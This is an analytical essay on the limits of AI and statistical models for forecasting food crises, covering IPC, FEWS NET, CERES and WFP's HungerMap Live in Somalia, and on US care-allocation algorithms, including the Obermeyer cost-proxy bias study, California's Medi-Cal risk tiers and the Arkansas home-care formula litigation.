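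Models can forecast crises well even where they are rare. Crises were about as rare in Kenya's FEWS NET data as in Nigeria's IPC data, yet the forecast for Kenya scored 0.807. In Chad, however, the IPC model scored 0.104, not far above the 0.068 expected from guessing. Machefer and colleagues suggest building separate models for countries with different crisis rates and using methods designed for rare events.

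Another model, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), covers 52 countries. Its developers trained it on three years of data and tested it on data from 2025. The Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* reports that, at three months, the model had a recall of 87 percent and a precision of about 70 percent, so about three in ten alerts were false. The developers had chosen to favour recall. Readers cannot judge these figures without knowing what share of areas were in crisis, because flagging every area would give a recall of 100 percent and a precision equal to that share.

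### What predicts a crisis and what causes one

Machefer and colleagues also asked which variables their models relied on and whether those variables cause crises. They used SHAP for the first question, which divides each prediction among the model's input variables. The model depends more on variables with a larger average share.

For the second question, they compared unusually bad months in an area with other months in the same area. A month counted as a shock if, for example, fighting was at least one standard deviation above what was normal there. They then estimated

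effect = chance of crisis three months after a shock − chance of crisis without the shock

and adjusted for other things that might cause both the shock and the crisis, such as bad weather.

| Variable | Weight in predictions | Effect on the chance of an IPC crisis, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |
| INFORM index of a country's disaster risk | 2.05 | No estimate possible |
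| Low rainfall | 1.63 | +1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) |
| Sudden rise in food prices | 0.59 | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.8) |
| Conflict events (ACLED database) | 0.35 | +1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) |
| Conflict events (UCDP database) | 0.16 | +4.9 (3.1 to 6.8) |

Food prices were the strongest predictor, but the researchers did not detect an effect of prices on crises. Conflict events had the least weight in the predictions, but they had the largest effect on crises according to one of the two databases. Conflict also had a low weight in the IFPRI model, which surprised its developers.

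The two rankings differ because a variable can predict crises well without causing them. A persistently high food price is a good predictor because it separates places that are often in crisis from places that rarely are. The price may be high because a district is poor and far from a port, and such a district would be prone to hunger anyway. An outbreak of fighting is less common, so it helps with fewer predictions, but it can push a district into crisis within months.

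The causal estimates are weaker than the predictions. High food prices may do harm that the study did not detect, because months with high prices were often so unlike other months that the researchers had little to compare them with, and because the analysis could not pick up effects that took more than three months to appear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with FEWS NET phases, the effect of conflict held up, but the effects of low rainfall and sudden price rises did not. Even the 4.9-point effect of conflict could disappear if an unmeasured factor made both fighting and crisis about 1.4 times as likely.

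A predictor can help decide where food should go even if it does not cause hunger. If high prices correctly identify a district where people will be hungry, those people need food whatever the reason. But the SHAP ranking should not decide what to spend money on, because the top predictors may not be causes. A donor who read it as a list of causes might pay to bring down prices that are always high and have nothing ready when fighting breaks out. Machefer and colleagues warn against this.

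Tying money to the forecast itself also creates a risk. Malawi's insurance depended on rainfall, which farmers could not influence, but a government can cap official food prices. If the model's price data came from official markets, a cap might lower the predicted risk without anyone having more to eat, and the district could lose aid.

### CERES and its chosen coefficients

CERES is a much simpler system, with rules that its creator set by hand. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes weekly forecasts for 43 countries, which give the chance of Phase 3 or above, Phase 4 or above, and Phase 5 within 90 days. Pedersen founded the Norwegian company that runs the system. The company sells subscriptions, but the forecasts are free.

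CERES turns data on rain, vegetation, conflict, food prices, diets and the current IPC phase into stress scores between 0 and 1. It multiplies each score by a coefficient and adds up the results. For Phase 4 or above, the main part of the formula is

score = −3.80 + 4.50 × overall stress + 3.20 × stress from the current IPC phase + other terms

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A country goes into Tier 1, "Emergency Alert", if this chance is at least 50 percent or if at least three kinds of warning sign appear together. Tier 2 is a warning and Tier 3 is a watch.

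Pedersen chose the coefficients from the research literature and 87 past records. In an example from the paper, a country in Phase 3 has an overall stress of 0.45 and a stress from the current phase of 0.50, and the other terms are zero. Its score of −0.175 gives it a 46 percent chance of Phase 4 or above, which puts it in Tier 2. Raising the coefficient for the current phase by 20 percent, to 3.84, would raise the chance to 54 percent and move the country to Tier 1, with no change in hunger. When Pedersen varied all the coefficients by up to 20 percent, four of the 43 countries changed tier.

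The paper's checks rule out little more than obvious faults in the formula. CERES put four past crises in Tier 1: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Yemen in 2021 and Tigray in 2022. Pedersen already knew about these crises when choosing the coefficients and calls the exercise a sanity check. It also left out countries that were not in crisis, so a system that put every country in Tier 1 would have passed.

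A second check used about 17 of the 87 records and measured how often CERES ranked a worse case above a milder one. It scored 0.84, where chance is 0.5, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 1. Pedersen calls this consistent with chance, but the interval excludes 0.5. A stronger reason to doubt the result is that Pedersen had used the same 87 records to set the coefficients.

Unlike the IPC and FEWS NET, CERES publishes every forecast as a dated probability and keeps it in a public record that Pedersen promises never to edit. After 90 days, the system compares each forecast with the IPC's classification. The first results were due from May 2026, and Pedersen planned to score the system after 100 forecasts. Only that record can show whether countries given a 70 percent chance of crisis fall into crisis about 70 percent of the time. Without such evidence, a donor who funds Tier 1 countries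 first is relying largely on one person's judgement about coefficients.

### FEWS NET's case for analysts

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025. When it returned that June, governments and agencies were asking whether AI could do its job for less. Its principal engineer, Dave English, phrased their question to Ferris as "Why don't you just use AI for everything?" (*Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*).

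Button (2026) explains in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* that FEWS NET tried to track cattle herds in East Africa with satellite images taken at noon each day, when cattle shelter under trees. The images showed no animals, and Ferris writes that the herds appeared to have died. A model that counted the herds as dead would have predicted severe hunger among families who still owned their main source of food and income.

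FEWS NET staff also argue that a model trained on data about herders in the Horn of Africa may fail among coffee growers in Central America. The model may also be unable to account for a kind of shock missing from its training data, such as the war in Ukraine, which cut off exports of wheat and fertiliser. They add that governments sometimes publish false figures for harvests or inflation, and that when a forecast is used to decide who gets food, someone has to be able to explain it and take responsibility for it.

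*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, a commentary in *Nature Food* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger example. In East Africa in 2022, some households were in the most severe phase of hunger, but the representative surveys did not show how bad things were. According to the University of Maryland, analysts knew that the household hunger scale had shortcomings, and they recognised the crisis early by also looking at debts, livestock sales and how thin the animals were. A model using only the survey data would probably have missed it.

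FEWS NET uses machine learning to clean data and forecast weather, and large language models to search thousands of old reports for links between causes of hunger. The commentary's 15 authors include Machefer, FEWS NET staff, and Yanyan Liu, who leads the IFPRI work. They all want analysts to review forecasts before anyone acts on them and, according to WorldPop, also want independent auditors to approve the models.

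### How good are the analysts?

The best reply to FEWS NET starts with the cattle example. The mistake came from the timing of the images, and a person who had only those images would have made it too. Someone who knew how cattle behave had to correct it, but only once, because engineers could then use images from another time of day or tell the model to ignore the ones taken at noon. The example shows that models need local knowledge, but not that an analyst has to make every forecast.

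Analysts' forecasts are also only slightly more accurate than assuming nothing will change. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared FEWS NET's short-term projections with its later assessments in 24 African countries and Yemen. The projections were right 78 percent of the time, and a forecast of no change was right 76 percent. The projections' accuracy was about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions were stable, but 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia.

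Analysts struggle with new shocks as well. In mid-2020 FEWS NET overestimated how quickly COVID-19 would worsen hunger, particularly in Yemen and Sudan. In late 2019 its accuracy in Somalia fell sharply because rain forecasts were badly wrong and floods followed a long drought.

*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) found that FEWS NET's longer-range projections for Somalia matched later assessments 62 percent of the time, and the IPC's 65 percent. Both systems were least accurate when they projected Phase 3 or 4, the phases that matter most to donors, and those projections were right less than half the time. FEWS NET's projections were too severe in 27 percent of cases and too mild in 12 percent.

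Some of those errors may be warnings that brought enough aid to prevent a crisis. Hope Michelson, a co-author of the study of undercounting, told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". But deliberate caution would produce the same pattern, and these comparisons cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A model's forecasts face the same problem, so the comparisons don't automatically favor the models.

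A fixed model has the advantage of always applying the same rule, whereas *Inside the black box* found that working groups sometimes do not. But this consistency does not help if the rule is wrong, as it was in Malawi.

None of this shows that models forecast better than analysts. Machefer and colleagues compared their models with a forecast of no change, not with FEWS NET's projections for the same areas and months. Seyffer and colleagues mention an earlier model that did about as well as FEWS NET in herding areas, a narrow comparison. FEWS NET's projections are public, so researchers could compare models with them more broadly. Until they do, an agency that replaces analysts with a model to save money will not know how many more crises it will miss.

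The case for models is strongest where there are no analysts. Liu told Devex, "We are not trying to replace IPC or FEWS NET", according to IFPRI's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (2025). Even where there are no analysts, models need people on the ground. When FEWS NET went offline, a Columbia University team began building an AI agent called FamineWatch to fill part of the gap. Its biggest problem was a lack of data, and the team relied on contacts in Ethiopia to check the results, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute. Child malnutrition is even harder to forecast from a distance. *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models built on satellite and other remote data had shown little skill at it, and uses frequent field measurements to improve them.

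A more modest use of AI would be to monitor the assumptions behind analysts' own projections. Roelvink (2024), in *Developing a monitoring process for IPC Acute Food Insecurity analyses*, set out to build an AI system for this with the IPC, and found that analysts first had to turn their assumptions into numerical thresholds that a computer could check. In a trial, 18 IPC experts in Malawi tried to set these thresholds, with encouraging but incomplete results. In the IPC's May 2026 projections for Sudan, analysts assumed average or better rain. If they had written down how little rain would invalidate the projections, a simple program could have alerted them if rainfall fell that low, and they could then have decided what it meant for hunger.

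## HungerMap Live: AI forecasts while hunger surveys are cut

Hunger forecasting models are trained on interviews with households about what they ate, and the number of interviews has fallen sharply since 2025. The World Food Programme (WFP), whose surveys supply much of the evidence for IPC analyses, has cut its interviews by more than a quarter. Meanwhile, it has released a new version of HungerMap Live, a public website that uses AI to forecast hunger. In Somalia, where WFP reaches only one in ten people in need, its staff use the site when deciding which communities to help first.

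### Less evidence

The US aid freeze shut down FEWS NET in January 2025. Tanya Boudreau, who works there, told NPR (2025) that it was "the first and only time that we've been offline". Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reports that parts of the service returned in mid-April and the website at the end of June, and that the State Department was about to take over its management. The closure disrupted two of that year's three regular rounds of analysis.

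NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular brief on food aid needs, after the US government had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk of Refugees International suspected that officials did not want their own system to document the damage from the cuts. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September. The omission meant aid agencies lost a second assessment of Somalia during a severe crisis.

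The cuts to surveys have had less publicity:

| | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WFP household interviews | 1.1 million (2024) | 800,000 |
| WFP offices with real-time monitoring | 35 (2022) | 18 |
| FAO emergency survey interviews | 170,000 (2024) | 118,000 |

WFP also cut its household surveys from two rounds a year to one and stopped monitoring some places it thought less vulnerable, according to the Center for Global Development. In the March 2026 round of West Africa's Cadre Harmonisé, only two of 18 countries could collect new data, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026).

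### Why the global count fell

The global hunger count fell from 296 million people in 2024 to 266 million in 2025 mainly because it covered 47 countries instead of 53, according to FAO and WFP (2026). The 2025 count left out Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, the Republic of the Congo, and displaced people in Algeria and Ecuador. Together, these five populations had more than 27 million people in Phase 3 or above in 2024, equal to about nine-tenths of the apparent fall.

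In the 30 countries and territories with comparable figures for both years, the number of people in Phase 3 or above fell by only 2 or 3 million. Bangladesh alone reported a drop of 7.6 million, so the number rose by about 5 million in the rest. The share of everyone covered who were in Phase 3 or above rose slightly, from 22.7 to 22.9 percent. The share is a better guide than the total, although it also depends on which countries drop out.

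The World Bank estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in 2025, or 13 percent, lived in countries without eligible data. It had to estimate the 44 million without the usual evidence. But the same article puts the share of people outside official monitoring at "nearly one in three", a figure repeated in the World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*. The larger figure may come from counting countries instead of people, since 18 of the 65 selected countries and territories, or 28 percent, had no eligible data.

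### From filling gaps to forecasting

WFP launched HungerMap Live in January 2020 to cover more than 90 countries. Some had real-time monitoring, in which callers phoned a few households in each area every day. WFP used a 30-day rolling average, so five calls a day would give a sample of 150 households. For areas without up-to-date surveys, the map showed a model's estimate.

The model used XGBoost, a decision-tree method. According to WFP's *HungerMap LIVE* (2021), the model estimated the share of people who ate too little or too poorly, and the share who relied heavily on measures such as skipping meals. It used the latest survey result, if there was one, along with data on conflict deaths, rainfall, vegetation, cereal prices, inflation and the brightness of night-time lights.

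These estimates of current hunger are called nowcasts. Piovani (2024), in *Modelling and Forecasting Food Insecurity*, a presentation for WFP, distinguished them from forecasts of hunger 30, 60 or 90 days ahead. WFP updated its nowcasts every night in 53 countries, including many without real-time monitoring. It was still piloting forecasts in five countries, and used them only where it had real-time monitoring. Piovani warned that the nowcasts worked poorly in conditions unlike those in the training data and were slow to reflect sudden shocks such as fighting or an earthquake.

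The version WFP released in April 2026 covers just over 50 countries and includes forecasts for 16 hunger hotspots. Google supported the predictive modelling. The site also combines IPC results, official statistics, prices and weather data with the work of more than 300 analysts, and shows what is driving hunger in each place. In the same announcement, WFP reported that its data footprint had shrunk by 25 percent in a year.

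### What does 95 percent accuracy mean?

Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, wrote for the Center for Global Development that a collaboration with Google Research lets WFP forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead "with 95 percent accuracy". He did not explain how WFP measured accuracy, what it compared the forecasts with, or where it tested them. WFP's announcement of the new site includes no accuracy figure.

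The model presumably forecasts the share of households with insufficient food consumption. This is only one indicator that IPC analysts use, and forecasting it well is not the same as forecasting an IPC phase, malnutrition or deaths. "95 percent accuracy" could then mean that the forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or that 95 percent of them put an area on the right side of a cut-off. It could also mean that the true figure fell within the stated margin of error 95 percent of the time.

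A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring with spatio-temporal additive Gaussian process* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) tested XGBoost, the method WFP has used for HungerMap, on surveys from Nigeria and Chad by hiding the results for some regions and predicting them from the others. It also tested a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that nearby places and weeks are similar.

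| | XGBoost, Nigeria | Gaussian process, Nigeria | XGBoost, Chad | Gaussian process, Chad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Average width of the 95% interval, in percentage points | 3.7 | 33.9 | 3.0 | 29.4 |
| Survey results that fell inside the interval | 25% | 99% | 19% | 97% |

XGBoost was about 95 percent accurate in both countries, measured by average error. But its 95 percent intervals contained the survey result only 25 percent of the time in Nigeria and 19 percent in Chad. A planner shown a range of 38 to 42 percent would have thought the estimate precise, though the survey figure was probably outside that range. The study tested filling gaps, not forecasting, and the models Google supported may do better.

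The comparison matters as much as the measure. In Nigeria and Chad, WFP releases its survey results as averages over the previous 90 days. The figure for 30 days from now will therefore share 60 of its 90 days with today's figure. Suppose 40 percent of households have been short of food throughout the past 90 days, and the share jumps to 55 percent for the next 30. The new average will be

(60 × 40 + 30 × 55) / 90 = 45 percent

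If hunger rose sharply in a month, by 5 points, a forecast of no change would still be 95 percent accurate by the first measure. To show that its forecasts are useful, WFP would need to publish their errors next to those of a no-change forecast, with separate results for months when hunger changed quickly and for places without recent surveys. It has done something like this before. Piovani reported a test of several methods on 12 successive 60-day forecasts in four countries, with particular attention to how well they predicted worsening hunger.

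### Somalia in 2026

In January 2026 the United States, once Somalia's largest donor, froze nearly all of its humanitarian aid to the country. It accused Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a WFP warehouse. WFP had been feeding about 2 million Somalis a month with American support. By August it was feeding 350,000, on half rations, Konyndyk told NPR.

The shortage got worse during the year. This table uses the May analysis by the IPC (2026) and the September findings in FSNAU's *A New Risk of Famine Arises* (2026), and counts food aid from all agencies:

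| Months of 2026 | People in Phase 3 or above | People whom planned food aid would reach |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 6.0 million | Nearly 700,000 (12%) |
| July to September | 5.1 million | 411,500 (8%) |
| October to December | 5.4 million | Fewer than 100,000 (under 2%) |

About 1.9 million people were in Phase 4 in the spring. Even if every ration had gone to these people, almost 1.2 million of them would have received nothing. People can therefore rank low in WFP's order of priority and still not have enough to eat.

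Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in Somalia, told Steinberg that the tool helps WFP "prioritise with stronger evidence" but "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable". This is close to explicit rationing, but Steinberg's UN News article, *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families*, does not name the communities that ranked lower.

It does describe one that ranked high: Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu. WFP staff used HungerMap Live to identify urgent need there, and WFP gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Renk said WFP had known about the danger in advance, instead of waiting for children's malnutrition to lead to displacement or death.

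It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the AI. In April, WFP and two Somali data agencies surveyed 10 of the 35 hotspots that analysts had identified in January. In Burhakaba, 37.1 percent of children were already acutely malnourished, and on 14 May the IPC warned of a risk of famine there. WFP also released the new HungerMap in April. The site may have flagged the district earlier, or helped WFP act faster once it had the survey results, but Steinberg gives no date for its forecast.

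The aid seems to have helped. By August the malnutrition rate in Burhakaba had fallen to 22.6 percent, which FSNAU attributes largely to more health and nutrition aid and to better food supplies. Part of the fall may instead be due to seasonal conditions, which improved more than expected across Somalia, or to some of the hungriest families leaving. A district that stands out for one extremely high survey result will also tend to have a lower one next time, even without help.

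### The districts that ranked lower

The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Joint Monitoring Report* (2026) uses another model, with data up to May, to estimate where conditions might worsen to Phase 4 or beyond. It ranks Burhakaba sixth among the ten districts at highest risk, after Jowhar, Bu'aale, Kurtunwaarey, Baraawe and Diinsoor. This list may be no better than WFP's, because almost half of the model's critical alerts were for fuel prices, which had risen nearly everywhere. But if WFP put Burhakaba ahead of those five districts, someone should check why the two rankings differed.

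FEWS NET (2026) had also warned of a risk of famine over a much wider area, in farming and herding areas across the southern Somali regions of Bay, Bakool and Gedo. It expected Phase 4 in many other places, including 12 large settlements of displaced people. In the IPC's May figures, Bay, which includes Burhakaba, had 297,000 people in Phase 4, and Mudug, in central Somalia, had 247,000. WFP's account of its success in Burhakaba does not show how much food went to Mudug, or whether the same food would have done more good there.

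Baidoa, also in Bay, was not among the ten districts on the statistics bureau's list. Yet by late August, Médecins Sans Frontières had found that half the children under five in camps near the town were malnourished, and in September the IPC warned of a risk of famine among Baidoa's displaced people. Many families may have arrived after May, too late to be counted in the model's data. A district-wide average can also hide conditions in its camps.

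WFP could test whether its AI ranking helps by publishing it before sending food, next to the list it would otherwise have used, such as the IPC's latest phases, and then surveying the districts where the two differ. If each list has ten districts and nine are on both, the AI changes the outcome for only two districts, the one it added and the one it removed. Surveys in the other nine would show only whether aid works, because those districts would get food under either list.

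WFP would also need to survey districts it did not help. Suppose it ranks 40 districts, sends food to the top 10 and surveys only those. It will probably find hungry people in all of them, and the ranking will look right. If it also surveys 10 of the other 30, chosen at random, and finds two as badly off as the ones it helped, the best estimate is that it missed about six of the 30.

At 150 households per district, this check would take 1,500 interviews. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, or at most about $38 for each of its 800,000 interviews. At that rate, the check would cost around $56,000. Interviews in remote parts of Somalia could cost ten times as much, but the total would be only 0.3 percent of the extra $192 million WFP was seeking for Somalia up to January 2027.

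### Can a model replace a lost survey?

Among the people who run HungerMap, Steinberg writes that its data cannot replace assessments on the ground, and Bauer calls interviews with vulnerable families the foundation of efforts to predict food crises. But donors who have to cut spending may find it easier to cut surveys if the website still shows an estimate for every district.

One good reason to rely on models is that the alternative may be an old figure or none, because WFP cannot carry out unfunded surveys and its staff often cannot enter besieged towns. The models' average errors of 4 to 5 percentage points in Nigeria and Chad are also not much larger than those of a small survey. If 40 percent of households in an area are short of food, a random sample of 150 will be wrong by about 3 points on average through chance alone. Models can also update their estimates every night, and anyone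 who runs the same model gets the same result, an advantage that Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025) emphasises.

Models can also draw attention to places that surveyors have neglected. WFP did not survey some Nigerian states because they seemed stable, so the map would have had no data for them without a model. Kopp and colleagues estimated that in several of these states, including Ebonyi and Bayelsa, more than 40 percent of households had insufficient food at some point in 2023, which counts as very high.

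However, nobody can check those estimates, because WFP did not survey those states. Kopp and colleagues add that the model may be less accurate there than in their tests. They could test it only in states that WFP had surveyed, and WFP did not choose those states at random. If a model wrongly ranks a district as safe and WFP stops surveying it, there will be no new survey data to correct the mistake.

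A model trained before the cuts will keep producing estimates, but the link between its data and hunger can change. In 2026, traders in southern Somalia began refusing Somali shillings, and the currency lost value. A model with no such event in its training data could easily misjudge what families could afford, while an interviewer would find out by asking what they had eaten that week. Surveys also tend to stop when they are most needed. Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026) reports that countries are much less likely to survey household incomes and spending during wars, recessions, disasters and epidemics, but that phone surveys have worked even in Myanmar's civil conflict.

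Some of the speed people credit to AI comes from WFP's daily phone surveys. In Piovani's examples from Afghanistan, Somalia, Haiti and Guinea, these surveys detected worsening hunger 67 to 99 days before the IPC published it. In 2024 WFP made forecasts only for countries with those surveys, and by 2025 about half of the offices that had run them had stopped. Agreement between HungerMap and the IPC is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because IPC analysts use WFP's surveys and HungerMap includes the IPC's results.

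The argument for replacing surveys fails mainly because errors would go unnoticed. Using models to fill a temporary gap, or to decide where to send surveyors next, is much easier to defend. Kopp and colleagues suggest resuming surveys wherever the top of the model's 95 percent interval stays above the threshold for high food insecurity for a set period. This works only if the intervals contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. Suppose the threshold is 40 percent and a model estimates 30 percent in a state that nobody surveys. The top of the interval would be about 47 percent if it were as wide as the Gaussian process's in Nigeria, so WFP would send surveyors, but only about 32 percent if it were as narrow as XGBoost's, so WFP would not.

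## Two care algorithms in the United States

American hospitals and state agencies also use risk models and formulas to decide who gets extra care. Nobody can check a hunger forecast for a district that surveyors never visit, but patients have diagnoses, blood tests and bills, so researchers could compare one hospital risk score with how ill people actually were. In Arkansas, disabled people sued the state over a formula that set their hours of home care.

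### A score that predicted cost

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a doctor. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

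The tool and the hospital's rules worked like this:

1. The tool took a year of insurance claims, which gave each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, but not race.
2. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Cost was its target variable.
3. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme.
4. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

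The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. People who can't easily get to a clinic or leave work, or who distrust doctors, have smaller medical bills, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. A sicker Black patient could therefore cost as much as a healthier White patient and get the same score, and predicting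 cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

This comes close to covert rationing, though probably nobody intended it. The health system had spent less on Black patients in the past, so the tool rated them as needing less. Asking what would happen if the budget doubled would not reveal the problem. The hospital could have lowered the threshold and admitted more people, but healthier White patients would still have ranked above sicker Black patients.

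### How much would a better target help?

Obermeyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they started with the patients above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7 percent were Black. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

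That figure measures the size of the gap and is not an estimate of what a new tool would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance. The swaps also went only one way, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gained a place.

In the second correction, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target variable. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 percent.

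| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent to changing the target, but in the experiment that changed the target, the share rose from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. Changing the target still nearly doubled the share, and it required no new kind of data or model.

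Avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cares most about its budget, because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. There is a case for predicting total cost, since these programmes exist partly to save money and the cost model found more of the expensive patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that care management does not reduce spending overall. Counting chronic conditions has a different weakness, which is that a mild condition counts as much as a grave one. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from a nurse's help, and hospitals instead assume that the sickest would gain most.

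Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Requiring a doctor to review each case is therefore weak protection if the doctor starts from a misleading score.

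The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Do risk scores still predict cost?

Many care algorithms predict cost. Milliman's *Unlock superior population health insights* (2026) tests the company's latest commercial score on how well it predicts annual spending, as well as emergency visits and hospital stays. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, a Norwegian study from March 2026, presents models that predict who will be expensive and proposes using them to guide preventive care. Cost may follow need more closely in a publicly funded system like Norway's, but only if people with the same illness get similar treatment.

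Past cost does not even predict future cost very well. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, published in June 2026, points out that patients who are expensive one year usually cost less the next. A programme that selects them can therefore appear to have saved money when it has not.

Predicting spending makes more sense when the purpose is to pay insurers. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, uses predictions this way. But if a group has received too little care, a formula based on past spending won't pay insurers enough to make up the difference. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used data on 4.4 million people to show that a modified formula could raise payments for minority groups without worsening the overall fit.

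*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. An algorithm can pass the usual fairness checks and still predict the wrong thing, as the hospital score did, so *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to.

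According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), 79 percent of hospitals with predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. The hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than the ones they used in clinical care.

### California's new targets and its 10 percent cap

California has built a public alternative for Medi-Cal, its version of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes separate models for adults and children that predict serious health events, housing insecurity, and failure to get probably needed care. These models can flag someone who never sees a doctor after leaving an emergency department. A model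 that predicts cost may miss that person, because their care costs little. California's models still rely on insurance claims, which show only the illnesses that a doctor has recorded.

From 1 January 2027, health plans must use the resulting labels (low, medium-rising or high risk) to decide whom to contact first, according to the department's *About RSST*.

The state decided that only about 10 percent of members should be "high risk", because that is roughly how many the plans can handle. In tests on past data, about 57 percent of the adults flagged as high risk had one of the predicted outcomes within a year. The flagged group contained 23 percent of all the adults who did. If 10 percent of adults were flagged, the share of adults with a bad outcome was

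0.10 × 0.57 / 0.23 ≈ 0.25

A perfect model limited to 10 percent of adults could therefore have caught only 40 percent of those who had a bad outcome. California's models missed 77 percent of them, 60 percentage points because of the cap and 17 because of the models' mistakes.

The department based its high-risk threshold for pregnancy on how often bad outcomes occurred, instead of applying the cap. This classified about 27 percent of pregnancies as high risk. The same agency has therefore based "high risk" on how many people it can help in some cases and on how many are likely to come to harm in others.

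Publishing the cap and the reason for it makes the rationing explicit. But a nurse at a health plan who sees only "medium-rising" beside a name could easily mistake the label for a medical finding. The label would also change with the budget, since the department may raise the cap as plans gain capacity.

### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It serves people on Medicaid whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person got. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups.

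The software grouped people by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A person's group determined their hours of home-based care, and most people could get fewer than 40 a week. As with the IPC's phases, a small difference in someone's answers could abruptly change how much help they got.

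The Associated Press (2018) reported that the formula applied to about 8,000 people. Seven of them sued in January 2017. They said it had cut their hours of help by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce eight hours a day to about four and a half.

| Date | What the state courts decided |
|---|---|
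| 7 February 2017 | County judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. |
| 9 November 2017 | The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order. |
| 14 May 2018 | Griffen ruled that the department had not given proper public notice, and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it did. |
| The following week | Griffen held the department in contempt for bringing the formula back by emergency rule. |
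| April 2019 | The Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. |

The 2017 ruling protected the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court accepted that losing care would do them irreparable harm, and it did not make them go through the department's own appeals first. But the order covered only seven people, so the department could keep applying the formula to everyone else for the next 15 months.

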